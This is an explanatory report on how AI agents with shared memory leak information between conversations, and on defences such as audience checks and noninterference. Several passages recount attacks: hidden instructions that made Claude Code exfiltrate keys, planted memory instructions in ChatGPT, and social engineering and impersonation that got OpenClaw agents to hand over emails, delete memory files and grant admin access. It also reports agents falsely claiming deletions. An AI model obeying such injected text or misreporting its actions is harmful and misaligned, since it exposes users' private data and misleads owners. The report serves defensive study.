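# Preventing Leakage Between Contexts in AI Agents with Shared Memory

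## Agents that keep one memory for many conversations

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering messages, searching files, sending email and booking meetings. Many agents keep a memory across conversations. When an agent uses one memory to serve several people in private messages, group channels and separate servers, information from one person can reach another who has no right to it. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that looks up whatever is relevant to a question and includes it in the answer will leak information in ordinary use. Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in machines that hold data for users with different access rights, and many of their findings apply to agents, though not always easily.

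A loop makes the program an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly calls tools, which are other programs such as a web browser or a mail client, to complete a task that the user set in ordinary language. For example, a user might ask the agent to find mentions of an event in recent email and summarize them in a text file. The model requests an email search, reads the results, writes the summary and requests a file write.

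The model retains nothing between calls. Each time it runs, the surrounding software gives it a single text, the prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, the recent messages, the results of earlier tool calls and anything the software fetched from memory. Many papers call this text the "context", but that word is better kept for a conversation, channel or deployment with its own set of people, because leakage happens between these.

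### What an agent stores

Memory is whatever the software keeps to put into a later prompt. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a store M with three operations. Formation turns events into candidate records. Evolution merges, corrects or discards them. Retrieval selects what the model will read next, written as m = R(M, o, Q), where o is what the agent currently observes and Q is the task. The formula has no separate input for the people who will see the result, which is harmless when there is only one user.

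OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, is a convenient example because its memory consists of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one file holds a profile of the user, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The model writes most of this itself. Just before the software replaces a long conversation with a summary to keep it within the prompt's limit, it runs a silent extra turn that reminds the model to save what matters to the day's notes. A background job later adds the highest-scoring material to the long-term file. The software also keeps conversation transcripts.

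The agent needs an index to find what it has stored. Typically, the software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. OpenClaw combines this with keyword matching and can include old transcripts in the search. Other systems add a knowledge graph, which stores people, projects and dates as points and the relations between them as links. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys the methods for extracting, storing, retrieving and revising such links. The software can follow them from a launch to the person in charge of it and then to her calendar, even if the question mentioned neither the person nor the calendar.

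A memory item is a single stored record, such as a message, a note or an extracted fact. Derived memory is any item that the agent makes from other items, such as a summary or a graph entry.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, also hold facts, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research on this kind of knowledge from research on stored memory. The problems differ because a fact in the weights has no record that could carry a list of who may see it, and no retrieval step at which software could withhold it.

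### An invented example

The people and facts in this example are invented. Olga owns an agent, meaning that it acts on her behalf and she administers it. She shares a project channel with Alice and Bob. Carol, a client, talks to the agent on another server. The agent has received three facts.

| Item | Fact | Where the agent received it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Alice takes medical leave in March | Private message from Alice | Olga, Alice |
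| f2 | The launch has moved to May | Project channel | Olga, Alice, Bob |
| f3 | Carol's firm will pay up to 40,000 | Carol's server | Olga, Carol |

A participant is any person or other agent that takes part in a conversation with the agent. An item's audience is the set of participants with a right to see it. Olga belongs to every audience because the agent is hers, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) uses the same convention. The viewers are the participants who can see what the agent writes on the current turn, and they may differ from an item's audience.

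Bob now asks in the project channel who can run the launch. The viewers are Olga, Alice and Bob. From f2 alone, the agent can reply that the launch is in May and that either Alice or Bob might run it. With f1, it can also take into account that Alice will be away in March, when the launch needs preparation, and suggest that Bob run it or that somebody cover for Alice that month. The most useful answer for planning would therefore tell Bob about Alice's medical leave, or let him guess it, in a channel that Alice can read.

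f3 does not help with this question. It lies in the same store all the same, and if Bob went on to ask what the client could afford, it would be the most relevant item there.

### From record to release

f1 begins as a message in a transcript, and the model may also write a note: Alice away in March, medical. At that moment the messaging service has a list of who is in the conversation. If the note keeps only the words, the list is lost, and no later step can tell f1 from a fact that everybody has heard. A wrong list does the same damage.

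A nightly job might then condense the memory by merging f1 and f2 into a single line, "launch in May, Alice out in March." Bob is allowed to see only half of that line. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes this problem in a knowledge graph whose summaries of people and things could combine information from several audiences without recording where each part came from. The system withheld those summaries from everyone except the owner. Condensing also creates more copies, and Lin and colleagues point out that deleting the visible item may leave its content in summaries, indexes and logs.

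Bob's question then triggers a search. Because f1 is relevant to the question, a search that ranks by relevance alone will put it near the top. Lin and colleagues cite experiments with synthetic users in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosure to this step. The agent searched one pooled store, and the search returned another user's entries.

Information can enter a prompt by routes other than search. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty researchers probed OpenClaw agents on Discord (a group-chat service) and email for two weeks. According to the paper, the software loaded instructions, persona and user profile into every prompt, but loaded the long-term memory file only in private conversations. The search tool covered all the memory files, so the rule about loading that one file did not by itself determine what a search could add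 to a prompt. Recent messages and notices about activity elsewhere can also enter the prompt. In Liu's system, a buffer of recent messages, a store of summaries and a knowledge graph all fed the prompt, and each needed the audience check at a different point in the code.

Liu treats f1 entering the prompt as the decisive step, even though Bob has seen nothing yet and one could argue that no harm has occurred. The step is decisive because the model has then read the fact, and editing the reply afterwards cannot undo that. Whether Bob learns about the leave now depends on how the model happens to behave. Checking the reply is also a poor test of the memory system, since a model can give an acceptable answer while the prompt contains something it should not.

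The fact leaves the agent through a sink, which is any place the agent sends output, such as a channel, an email or a web request. The reply to Bob is the obvious sink, but others are easier to overlook. The agent could create a calendar entry called "cover for Alice's leave" that Bob can open, or put Alice's name and condition into a web search. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes an attack called SPORE, in which a malicious tool's response induces the agent to pass stored memories back in the arguments of its next tool call. The system had isolated the memory store for each user, but that did not prevent the leak through the tool call.

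If the agent mentions the leave in the project channel, its message becomes a new record there, and the correct audience for that record is Olga, Alice and Bob. The mistaken release has then copied f1 into a record with a wider audience, and the next search on Bob's behalf can properly return it.

### Why operators share memory anyway

The obvious remedy is to give every conversation its own memory, and some products do this partially. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes Claude Tag as Claude working inside a team's channels on the messaging service Slack, where anyone in a channel can use it. Anthropic keeps its memory per channel and per workspace, so a private channel for legal work has a separate memory from the engineers' channel.

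However, complete separation has a drawback that ordinary users would quickly notice. Suppose Bob sends the agent a private message asking when the launch is. He was in the channel when the date moved, so he will expect the agent to answer "May". An agent that separates its conversations completely cannot. Liu's main argument against such separation is that it prevents exposure by giving up recall that people have every right to.

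Vendors present shared memory as a selling point. By default, OpenClaw puts direct messages from every app into one rolling conversation. OpenClaw's *The main session* describes this design as "There is one brain", but recommends separate conversations once several people can write to the agent. Slack promotes an assistant that already has the decision made in a channel last month, so nobody has to brief it. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's product chief advises teams to keep channels public unless there is a specific reason not to, partly to give agents more information to use. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that one bot can save facts for the same user's other bots. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product that gives a whole team's agents the same chat history, code and documents.

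It is reasonable to want what these companies sell, but the items that make shared memory useful are often the ones that leak information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a scientific research group. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent writes her preferred methods and parameters into a shared playbook because they will improve later work. When another member asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the direction of her unpublished research. This kind of leak doesn't require an attack, and no single entry in the playbook has to look like a secret.

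### Gates on reading and rules on flow

Access control determines whether a person or program may read a piece of data, while information-flow control restricts where that data, and anything computed from it, may go afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) illustrates the difference with an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent. A hidden instruction in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and send them out inside a network lookup, using the command "ping", which was on the list of commands that could run without human approval. Access control can allow the agent to read the file and to run the command, each for good reasons, without restricting the movement of data from one to the other.

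Access control can also fail to protect f1 in the project channel. Slack states that its AI features use only data that the member making the request can already see, which is access control. If the agent in the invented example followed such a rule and Alice asked the question instead of Bob, the request would pass the check because Alice may read f1, and the agent would post its answer where Bob can read it. A stricter rule would check everyone who can see the answer. Even that would fail if Olga asked in private for a launch plan, which may properly use everything the agent holds, and the agent then saved the plan to a folder that Bob can open. To catch this, the software has to apply the restriction on f1 to the plan as well.

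Both mechanisms can serve confidentiality, which concerns who learns something, or integrity, which concerns whether the stored information should be believed. If Bob wrongly tells the channel that the launch is in June, everyone who reads the record has a right to read it, but the record is false. Kerner notes that with shared memory such an error affects the whole team. An error can also arise without anyone saying anything false. Lin and colleagues mention summaries that turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. A defence may protect only one of these properties. The audience rule in Liu's first paper stops a planted falsehood from reaching people who were not present when the agent recorded it, but those who were present, including the owner, may still read and believe it.

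A failure of integrity can lead to a failure of confidentiality. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's desktop app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. Those instructions then made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Any guarantee about either property fails if certain parts of the system fail. These parts are called the trusted base because the guarantee relies on them, whether or not they are reliable. In older systems the base consists of hardware, the core of the operating system and a reference monitor, which checks each request against the policy. These components behave predictably, but a language model does not. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly refuses improper access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the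 remaining 1%. They suspect that provable defences may be impossible when the base includes such a component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore puts the model outside the base and treats it the way an operating system treats a program that might be hostile.

Liu's second paper does this for memory. The trusted base consists of the identities that messaging services supply, the software that matches an email address and a chat account to one person, the record of where each item came from, the stored audiences, and the code that decides whether to admit an item to a prompt. It also includes the requirement that every path into a prompt call that code. The model, the ranking of search results and any output filter are outside the trusted base. That still leaves a lot to get right. If the matching software mistakes Bob's new phone number for Alice's, the agent can give him f1 even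 though every check passes. A programmer who adds a new way to look things up and forgets the check exposes the whole store.

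## What counts as leakage between contexts, and how often it happens

Leakage between contexts occurs when an agent passes information it received in one context to someone outside the information's audience, without approval from anyone entitled to release it. Let A(m) be the audience of a memory item m, and let V be the viewers of an output. The output leaks m if it conveys any part of m and V includes someone outside A(m). A(f1) consists of Olga and Alice. Bob can read the project channel, so any mention of Alice's medical leave there is a leak, even if Alice asked the question.

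Hints also count as leakage, such as a suggestion that somebody cover for Alice in March. A disclosure counts even if nobody intends it and Bob doesn't want the information. But if Alice tells the agent that it may inform Bob, she adds him to the audience of f1, and the same suggestion becomes acceptable.

### Theft, invention and contamination

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Injection is a method that can result in leakage, so one event can be both. The SpAIware attack, for example, planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it send later conversations to an outsider. Another hidden instruction made Claude Code send out secret keys, but the agent had read the keys during the same task, so separate memories for separate conversations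 would not have helped. A filter that catches hostile instructions would not catch Bob's question, because it is an honest one.

Models also make things up. Suppose the agent tells Bob that Alice is having knee surgery, and nobody mentioned a knee. Alice might be just as upset, but the agent has not leaked anything about a knee, because it had no such information. Bob can't tell an invention from a leak, and a plausible guess may be right. Asking the agent doesn't help much either. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that bought an investor 72 eggs. Asked why, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list. The list had no such line, and the agent then said it had added the eggs for no reason. A record of the prompt is better evidence. If neither f1 nor anything derived from it was in the prompt,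 the model did not get Alice's leave from memory.

Contamination is an error in one person's results caused by something another person legitimately told the agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a hospital database. One user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, which the agent stores. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past twelve months, which is the wrong answer but reveals no secret.

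To measure how easily this happens, Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They tested two kinds of shared memory, with GPT-4o as the model. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records and keeps earlier questions and solutions as examples to copy. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the agent sees everyone's past requests. The researchers paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could solve without it, then ran those tasks with the convention in memory. The conventions spoiled 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU, two collections of hospital records, and 57.4% in the Slack simulation.

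These rates are high, but they apply to later tasks that the researchers chose because the tasks were related to the convention. An operator can't tell from these rates what share of all answers from a shared agent will be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tried a defence in which a model rewrites each interaction before the agent stores it, removing personal preferences and local conventions. Contamination fell to 6% in the Slack simulation, but only to 33% on eICU and 41% on MIMIC-III. The model rewrote the text but not the stored program code, so a rounding rule removed from the description could remain in the code that the agent copied. Users would often have no warning of a failure. Before the rewriting, 98% of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

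This defence would not protect Alice, because the rewriting deliberately keeps factual content, including f1. An audience check would block f1 but can miss conventions. If Bob tells the project channel to count a week as five working days, Alice is entitled to see that, so the check would let the agent apply his convention to her private schedule, where she may have meant something else by "a week".

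### Incidents with personal agents

In October 2026, news sites reported that an agent had posted a technology executive's bank balances in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies him as Shane Mac and the agent as Grok Bot, which he had connected to his bank account. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that the post also showed what he was spending his money on. This clearly fits the definition, because the balances were his own, his colleagues had no right to them, and by his account he was mortified.

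The cause is less certain. Ancell attributes the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. A short Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), attributes it to a mix-up between chat names. Both may be true, but they require different fixes. Separate storage would have prevented the leak if a bot working for the company found the bank data on the shared computer. It would not have helped if a bot that was supposed to have the data picked the wrong channel. In that case, the software needed to check who could read the destination.

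The product's design makes the first explanation plausible. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* describes bots that each have their own conversation and working context but share a computer. A user who sees separate conversations could easily assume that the files are separate too. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), an announcement on xAI's website, describes a later release that pools more, with bots that a whole team can use in Slack and Microsoft Teams and that "learn from everyone they work with".

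Meta's agent Muse may have caused another leak. Landymore mentions a man who said that Muse gave his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace, a site for second-hand sales, and sent them to his house without his knowledge. By his account this was a leak, but the case is less clear than that of the bank balances because sellers often give their address to buyers who collect in person. If he had asked Muse to arrange a sale, Meta could argue that he had implicitly agreed to share his address.

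An earlier incident inside Meta exposed far more data but falls outside the definition, because the agent did not carry the data from one conversation to another. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum, and the agent posted a reply there without permission. Another employee followed its advice, which for nearly two hours gave unauthorised employees access to systems holding sensitive company and user data. The agent did post its reply in the wrong place, as Grok Bot may have done, but the data became accessible because a person acted on bad advice.

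News reports show that personal agents leak information in ordinary use, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar posts went to the right channel or how many leaks went unnoticed.

### Live agents under pressure

The OpenClaw study by Shapira and colleagues shows in more detail how the failures happen. Its agents had their own email accounts, and people other than their owners could email them.

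One researcher got an agent he did not own, Ash, to hand over other people's email. He first accused Ash of violating privacy, and it apologised. He then said that time was running out and asked for a table of every email since the previous day, saying a list would be quicker to filter. Ash returned 124 records with sender addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it supplied the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

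In another test, the researchers gave an agent called Jarvis an invented owner and planted private details in his mailbox. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. A non-owner who claimed to be working with the owner's team then asked for a list of recent messages, and after that for the text of each one. Jarvis returned the full email, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The refusal depended on how the request described the information, so asking for the whole email got around it.

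An agent can also leak information while refusing a request. An agent called Doug declined a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address during the exchange.

Separating conversations can also make an agent less safe, as the impersonation case shows. A researcher whom Ash had already flagged as suspicious changed his Discord display name to that of the owner, Chris. In the same channel, Ash noticed that his user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, did not match Chris's. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to its earlier suspicions and accepted him as Chris. On his instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and character and gave him administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing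 instructions, which would let it check the owner's identity in every Discord channel without sharing private facts between them. This would not work on services that lack a stable ID.

An audience check that relied on display names would also have failed against this impostor, because it would have identified him as the owner, who belongs to every audience.

The study was meant to show that such failures exist, and its participants were trying to cause them, so the number of times they succeeded doesn't show how often an ordinary colleague would receive someone else's mail. The agents also had unusually wide permissions. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that has since had stronger successors.

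### Rates in a controlled test

*GATEMEM* (2026) attempts to measure leakage with a benchmark of 91 invented episodes set in medical, office, education and household settings. An average episode has 13 people and 223 turns, during which they state facts, change who may know what, and ask the agent to forget things. At 2,218 checkpoints across all episodes, a person asks the agent a question. The agent knows who is asking, the access policy, and either the history or what its memory retained from it, but not what the question is testing.

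The checkpoints fall into three groups of similar size: 728 where the person is entitled to an answer, 727 that test access control, and 763 that test whether the agent still gives out information after a request to delete it. The agent must label each response as an answer, a redacted answer, a refusal or a statement that it has no such memory. A second model, GPT-4o, then judges the response against a hidden list of protected facts.

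For access control, a response is a violation if it reveals a protected fact or has any label other than refusal or redacted answer. A leak therefore counts even if the response has one of those two labels. In one episode, a relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection, and a memory system confirmed which it was in a reply it labelled as redacted. A response with the wrong label also counts even if it reveals nothing, so the violation rate is not purely a leak rate.

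The table gives GPT-5.4's results as percentages. With "full history", the prompt included the entire episode so far. "Naive retrieval" fetched earlier turns by relevance, and "policy-aware retrieval" also used information about the requester and the access rules.

| Setting and method | Useful answers | Access violations | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
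| Medical, naive retrieval | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Medical, policy-aware retrieval | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Office, full history | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Office, naive retrieval | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| Office, policy-aware retrieval | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

The medical rows show that a filter can also block useful answers. Converted from percentages to counts, adding the policy information reduced violations from 48 to 21 across 192 access checkpoints, and reduced useful answers from 136 to 78 across the 210 checkpoints that call for an answer. The system lost about two useful answers for every violation it avoided. In one case it refused to show a pharmacist a current medication list that she was entitled to see.

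In the office setting, by contrast, the same change cut violations by a third and slightly increased the number of useful answers, so access control does not always cause the loss seen in the medical setting. *GATEMEM* attributes that loss to filtering that removes evidence the answer needs and to overcautious responses, and both depend on how well the filter fits the material.

Violation rates also vary widely by model. With full history in the office setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, committed violations at 69.0% of access checkpoints, about twice the rate of GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 19.3%. An operator who relies on the model to prevent leakage may therefore get very different protection after switching to a cheaper one.

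### Information that should be gone

A request to forget an item removes everyone from its audience. If Alice asks the agent to delete f1, the agent should no longer reveal it to anyone, including her. A later answer that confirms f1 is a failure even if the person asking once had a right to know it. *GATEMEM* tests this with attempts to recover deleted facts, including yes-or-no questions that invite the agent to confirm a detail. With GPT-5.4 and full history, failure rates ranged from 2.3% in the medical setting to 11.4% in the household setting. The highest rate for that model was 37.2%, with the A-MEM memory system in the education setting.

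The method that keeps everything in the prompt does comparatively well at forgetting, probably because the prompt also contains the request to delete. A search for Alice's leave can return the message about the leave but miss a later one that reads "please forget what I told you", which would make the old fact look current.

The benchmark checks only what the agent reveals, not whether the software has erased anything. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent can report deleting information that still exists. Ash said it had deleted a confidential email when it had only wiped its local mail setup, and its owner could still see the message in the provider's mailbox. Another time, Ash removed a researcher's name from its memory files at his request and told him the record was gone, but the whole conversation was still in the prompt.

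### Spillage inside the system

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in the notes that agents send each other and the lines they write to shared files, which nobody in the project channel would see. Their benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents and one member needs a decision, such as who should take a task. All the users cooperate, none attacks the system, and every task has a solution that respects everyone's privacy.

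Each fact has two labels. The first states whether the fact should influence the task, and the second lists the people who may know it, which is close to an audience as defined here. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches someone who is not on that list, or reaches a message or store that such a person's agent can read. An agent can use a fact appropriately and still commit a visibility violation, or use it inappropriately without committing one.

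In one arrangement, each user had their own agent, and the agents messaged one another directly. The researchers gave the agents no lasting memory and strongly instructed them to protect privacy. Better models leaked less, but all of them still sent some restricted facts to the wrong place. The rate of these visibility violations was 10.2% with Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest, and 13.1% with GPT-6 Astra. It was highest, at 33.6%, with Kimi K2.5, the model that ran Ash and Jarvis, and less than half that, at 15.2%, with its successor, Kimi K3.

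Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Gupta and colleagues then gave the agents memory. Each agent had a private store, and all could read and write a shared one. The agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, and they sent fewer messages, containing fewer inappropriate facts. But they wrote the restricted facts into memory instead, and total visibility violations rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. A test of the messages alone would have recorded an improvement in privacy.

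When a single agent held all the information, facts unrelated to the task surfaced only 0.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% for facts that looked relevant but should have had no influence. In one benchmark scenario, which closely resembles f1, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. These results suggest that when Bob asks about the launch, the agent is unlikely to reveal Carol's budget but could well reveal Alice's leave.

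The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a violation if it happened in any run, so these percentages are higher than the average for one run. Human annotators agreed with the visibility labels in 80.6% of cases, so people disagree about a fair number of them. For a single agent that serves everybody, the benchmark sets the visibility rate at 100% because all the users share that agent. Olga's agent would get that score before anybody asked it a question. Under the definition used here, sharing an agent creates the opportunity for a leak, but a leak requires that someone receive the information.

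The tests are also short, with one task each. Gupta and colleagues point out that leaks become more frequent as tasks accumulate, as the CIMemories benchmark showed for single-user agents.

### Scoring the answer or the prompt

With full history, every protected fact that anyone had mentioned was in GPT-5.4's prompt at every access checkpoint. The 10.4% violation rate in the medical setting measures how often the model then handled those facts badly. Liu proposes a test that counts a failure when a restricted item enters the prompt, and by that test the rate would be close to 100%. Policy-aware retrieval had almost the same rate of violations in its answers and was much less useful. But to the extent that it kept protected facts out of the prompt, the model could not reveal them, whatever anyone asked next, and scoring only the answers does not measure that benefit.

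The difference matters more when people can ask repeatedly. If each of ten sensitive questions had an independent 10.4% chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67%. Real questions are not independent, and the benchmark's questions are harder than most. But someone who wants a particular fact can rephrase the question. The researcher did this with Jarvis, which would have passed a test that stopped after the first refusal.

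Scoring the answer can also make a system with a poor memory look safe, because an agent that remembered nothing would leak nothing. In the household setting with GPT-5.4, a memory product called Mem0 had an access violation rate of 10.3%, compared with 16.8% for full history, but it gave useful answers to only 25.5% of legitimate questions, compared with 73.4%. *GATEMEM* multiplies the share of useful answers by the shares of access and deletion checkpoints that the system passes, so a system can't get a high overall score by failing to recall things.

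A judge who reads only the chat will also miss leaks elsewhere, such as in a calendar entry or in a line of a shared memory file that does no harm until a search returns it weeks later.

Scoring the prompt has its own weaknesses. It counts every restricted item in the prompt as a failure, even if the model uses the item without revealing it. For example, Olga might want the agent to steer a meeting away from March without explaining why, but a strict rule against restricted items in prompts would prevent this. The score also depends on the software keeping an accurate record of who may see each item. Outside testers usually can't score commercial products this way because they can't see the prompts.

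It might also have missed the leak of Mac's bank balances. If the agent was preparing a private summary for him, the balances belonged in that prompt, and the mistake came when the agent chose where to post. To find both kinds of error, a tester has to record what entered the prompt and who could read the output in each place it went.

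## Noninterference as the standard for a leak-free memory

Noninterference requires that Bob see what he would have seen if Alice had never told the agent about her leave. If this always holds, Bob cannot learn about the leave from the agent, however he phrases his questions. Under this standard, nobody has to judge whether a hint gives away part of a memory item, which people can disagree about.

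### The definition from 1982

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine that several people share. Each command moves the machine from one state to another, and in each state every user sees some output. Let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and let view_u(w) be what user u sees once the machine has carried them out. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from users in a group G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

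view_u(w) = view_u(P_G(w)).

This means that deleting everything the first group did must not change what the second group sees. If G contains only Alice and G′ only Bob, this condition is too strict, because it would forbid even Alice's posts in the project channel from affecting what Bob sees. Goguen and Meseguer also gave a version that deletes only chosen commands from chosen users. Olga's agent should meet the version that deletes Alice's private messages and keeps her channel posts.

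The condition also covers whether something exists. In one of their examples, the machine must keep telling a user that a file does not exist even after somebody else has created it. Liu applies the same idea to a knowledge graph, where looking up a person returns "not found" both when the graph has no entry and when the asker isn't allowed to see the entry. An agent that told Bob "I can't discuss Alice's absence" would violate the condition, since it would have no reason to write that if Alice had told it nothing. The *GATEMEM* benchmark, by contrast, accepts a refusal as correct behaviour.

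Earlier definitions of security described a mechanism for controlling access. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that a designer could follow such a definition exactly and still build an obviously insecure system. Noninterference specifies only a policy, so it covers leaks through a chat reply, a calendar entry or the choice of one name over another, without anyone having to list these routes in advance.

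Goguen and Meseguer left out two problems that matter for agents: verifying who a user is, and stopping people from drawing conclusions from information they are allowed to see. If Alice declines every March meeting in the project channel, Bob may guess that she will be away, even though the agent has not violated noninterference.

### Comparing two memories

Deleting commands is an awkward test for an agent whose memory already holds information, because the test assumes that the machine starts with no sensitive information and receives all of it through commands (Purdue University lecture notes, *Noninterference*). Many researchers compare two runs instead. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2015) start a small machine twice, from states that differ only in secret values, and require that the final states also differ only in secret values.

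Suppose two versions of the agent's memory, M and M′, agree on every item Bob may see and may differ in everything else. M might contain f1, while M′ might contain either nothing about Alice's leave or a message that she is free all March. If the agent were deterministic, noninterference would require it to show Bob exactly the same things with either memory.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even two runs with the same memory can give different replies. The condition therefore has to compare probabilities. For every possible y, where y is everything Bob sees,

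P(Bob sees y | M) = P(Bob sees y | M′).

Suppose that with f1 in memory, the agent suggests Bob for the launch 70% of the time and Alice 30%, and that without f1, it suggests Bob 40% of the time and Alice 60%. It never mentions leave. The agent could have given either suggestion without f1, so a judge reading a single reply would find nothing wrong. The agent still violates noninterference, because f1 changed the probabilities of its replies.

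*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) measures such a difference by total variation, the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event. Here it is 0.3. If both memories are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from one answer about which memory the agent has is right with probability ½(1 + 0.3), or 65%. If Bob gets ten independent answers and concludes that Alice is away when at least six of them name him, he is right about 84% of the time. He would need to know the two percentages first, but he could estimate them by experimenting with an agent of the same kind.

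He and colleagues found this kind of leak in a simulated shop. They gave an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the same errand in pairs of worlds that differed only in private details about the user. They then gave a second model what the merchant saw and had it guess which world the run came from. It was right about 78% of the time, and about 81% when the agent had instructions to protect privacy. A judge flagged runs in which the agent disclosed a private detail, but the second model was still right 61–65% of the time on the runs that were not flagged. In one unflagged run, the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

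A secret can even affect an answer on an unrelated subject. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's prompt, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. An observer with a copy of the model can calculate how probable the list would be under each candidate PIN. From one list, this method picked the right one of five possibilities (four PINs and no PIN) 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. The researchers then gathered about 20 lists for each PIN and discarded any that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number one digit away. From the remaining lists, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from among 10,000 candidates. Telling the model to act as if no password existed reduced the five-way accuracy only to 50.4%.

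Bob is unlikely to manage this against Olga's agent, because he would need the model's weights and a close copy of the prompt. The attack also did much worse on two other models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none on the other. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, which left little room for variation, accuracy fell to chance. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to expect exact noninterference from a model that has read the secret. The safer way to get it is to give the model the same prompt whether or not the secret exists.

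### A language with a proof

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a form of noninterference for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. They released the first version of the language in February 2026. It has commands for sending text to a model, receiving the reply, copying a conversation for a side task, and clearing a conversation. A conversation is the list of messages between the program and the model, and the model reads the whole list at each call.

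Every value and every conversation carries a label. When the program sends f1 to the model, the conversation takes on f1's restriction to Olga and Alice. The model's replies then carry the same restriction, as does everything computed by any code in those replies. A check before the project channel can therefore block both the replies and the computed values. To keep the main conversation unrestricted, the program can work on f1 in a side conversation and discard that conversation afterwards, but the result it brings back keeps its label.

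Missing messages can carry information too. Suppose a program sends the model an instruction to prefer Bob, but only if Alice is on leave. If she is not, the program sends nothing, and a simple label tracker leaves the conversation unrestricted. Bob then gets an answer and can conclude that Alice is available. The LLMbda interpreter stops the run in which Alice is on leave when the program tries to send a message that depends on a secret into an unrestricted conversation. This prevents the message from affecting an answer, but one run now stops while the other finishes.

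The theorem allows this difference, which is why Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive. For two runs whose starting points look the same to an observer, let μ(y) and ν(y) be the probabilities that the first and second run, respectively, finish and the observer sees y. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that the run never finishes or gets stuck at a check. The theorem guarantees a third set ω, also adding up to at most one, such that μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and ν(y) ≤ ω(y) for every y.

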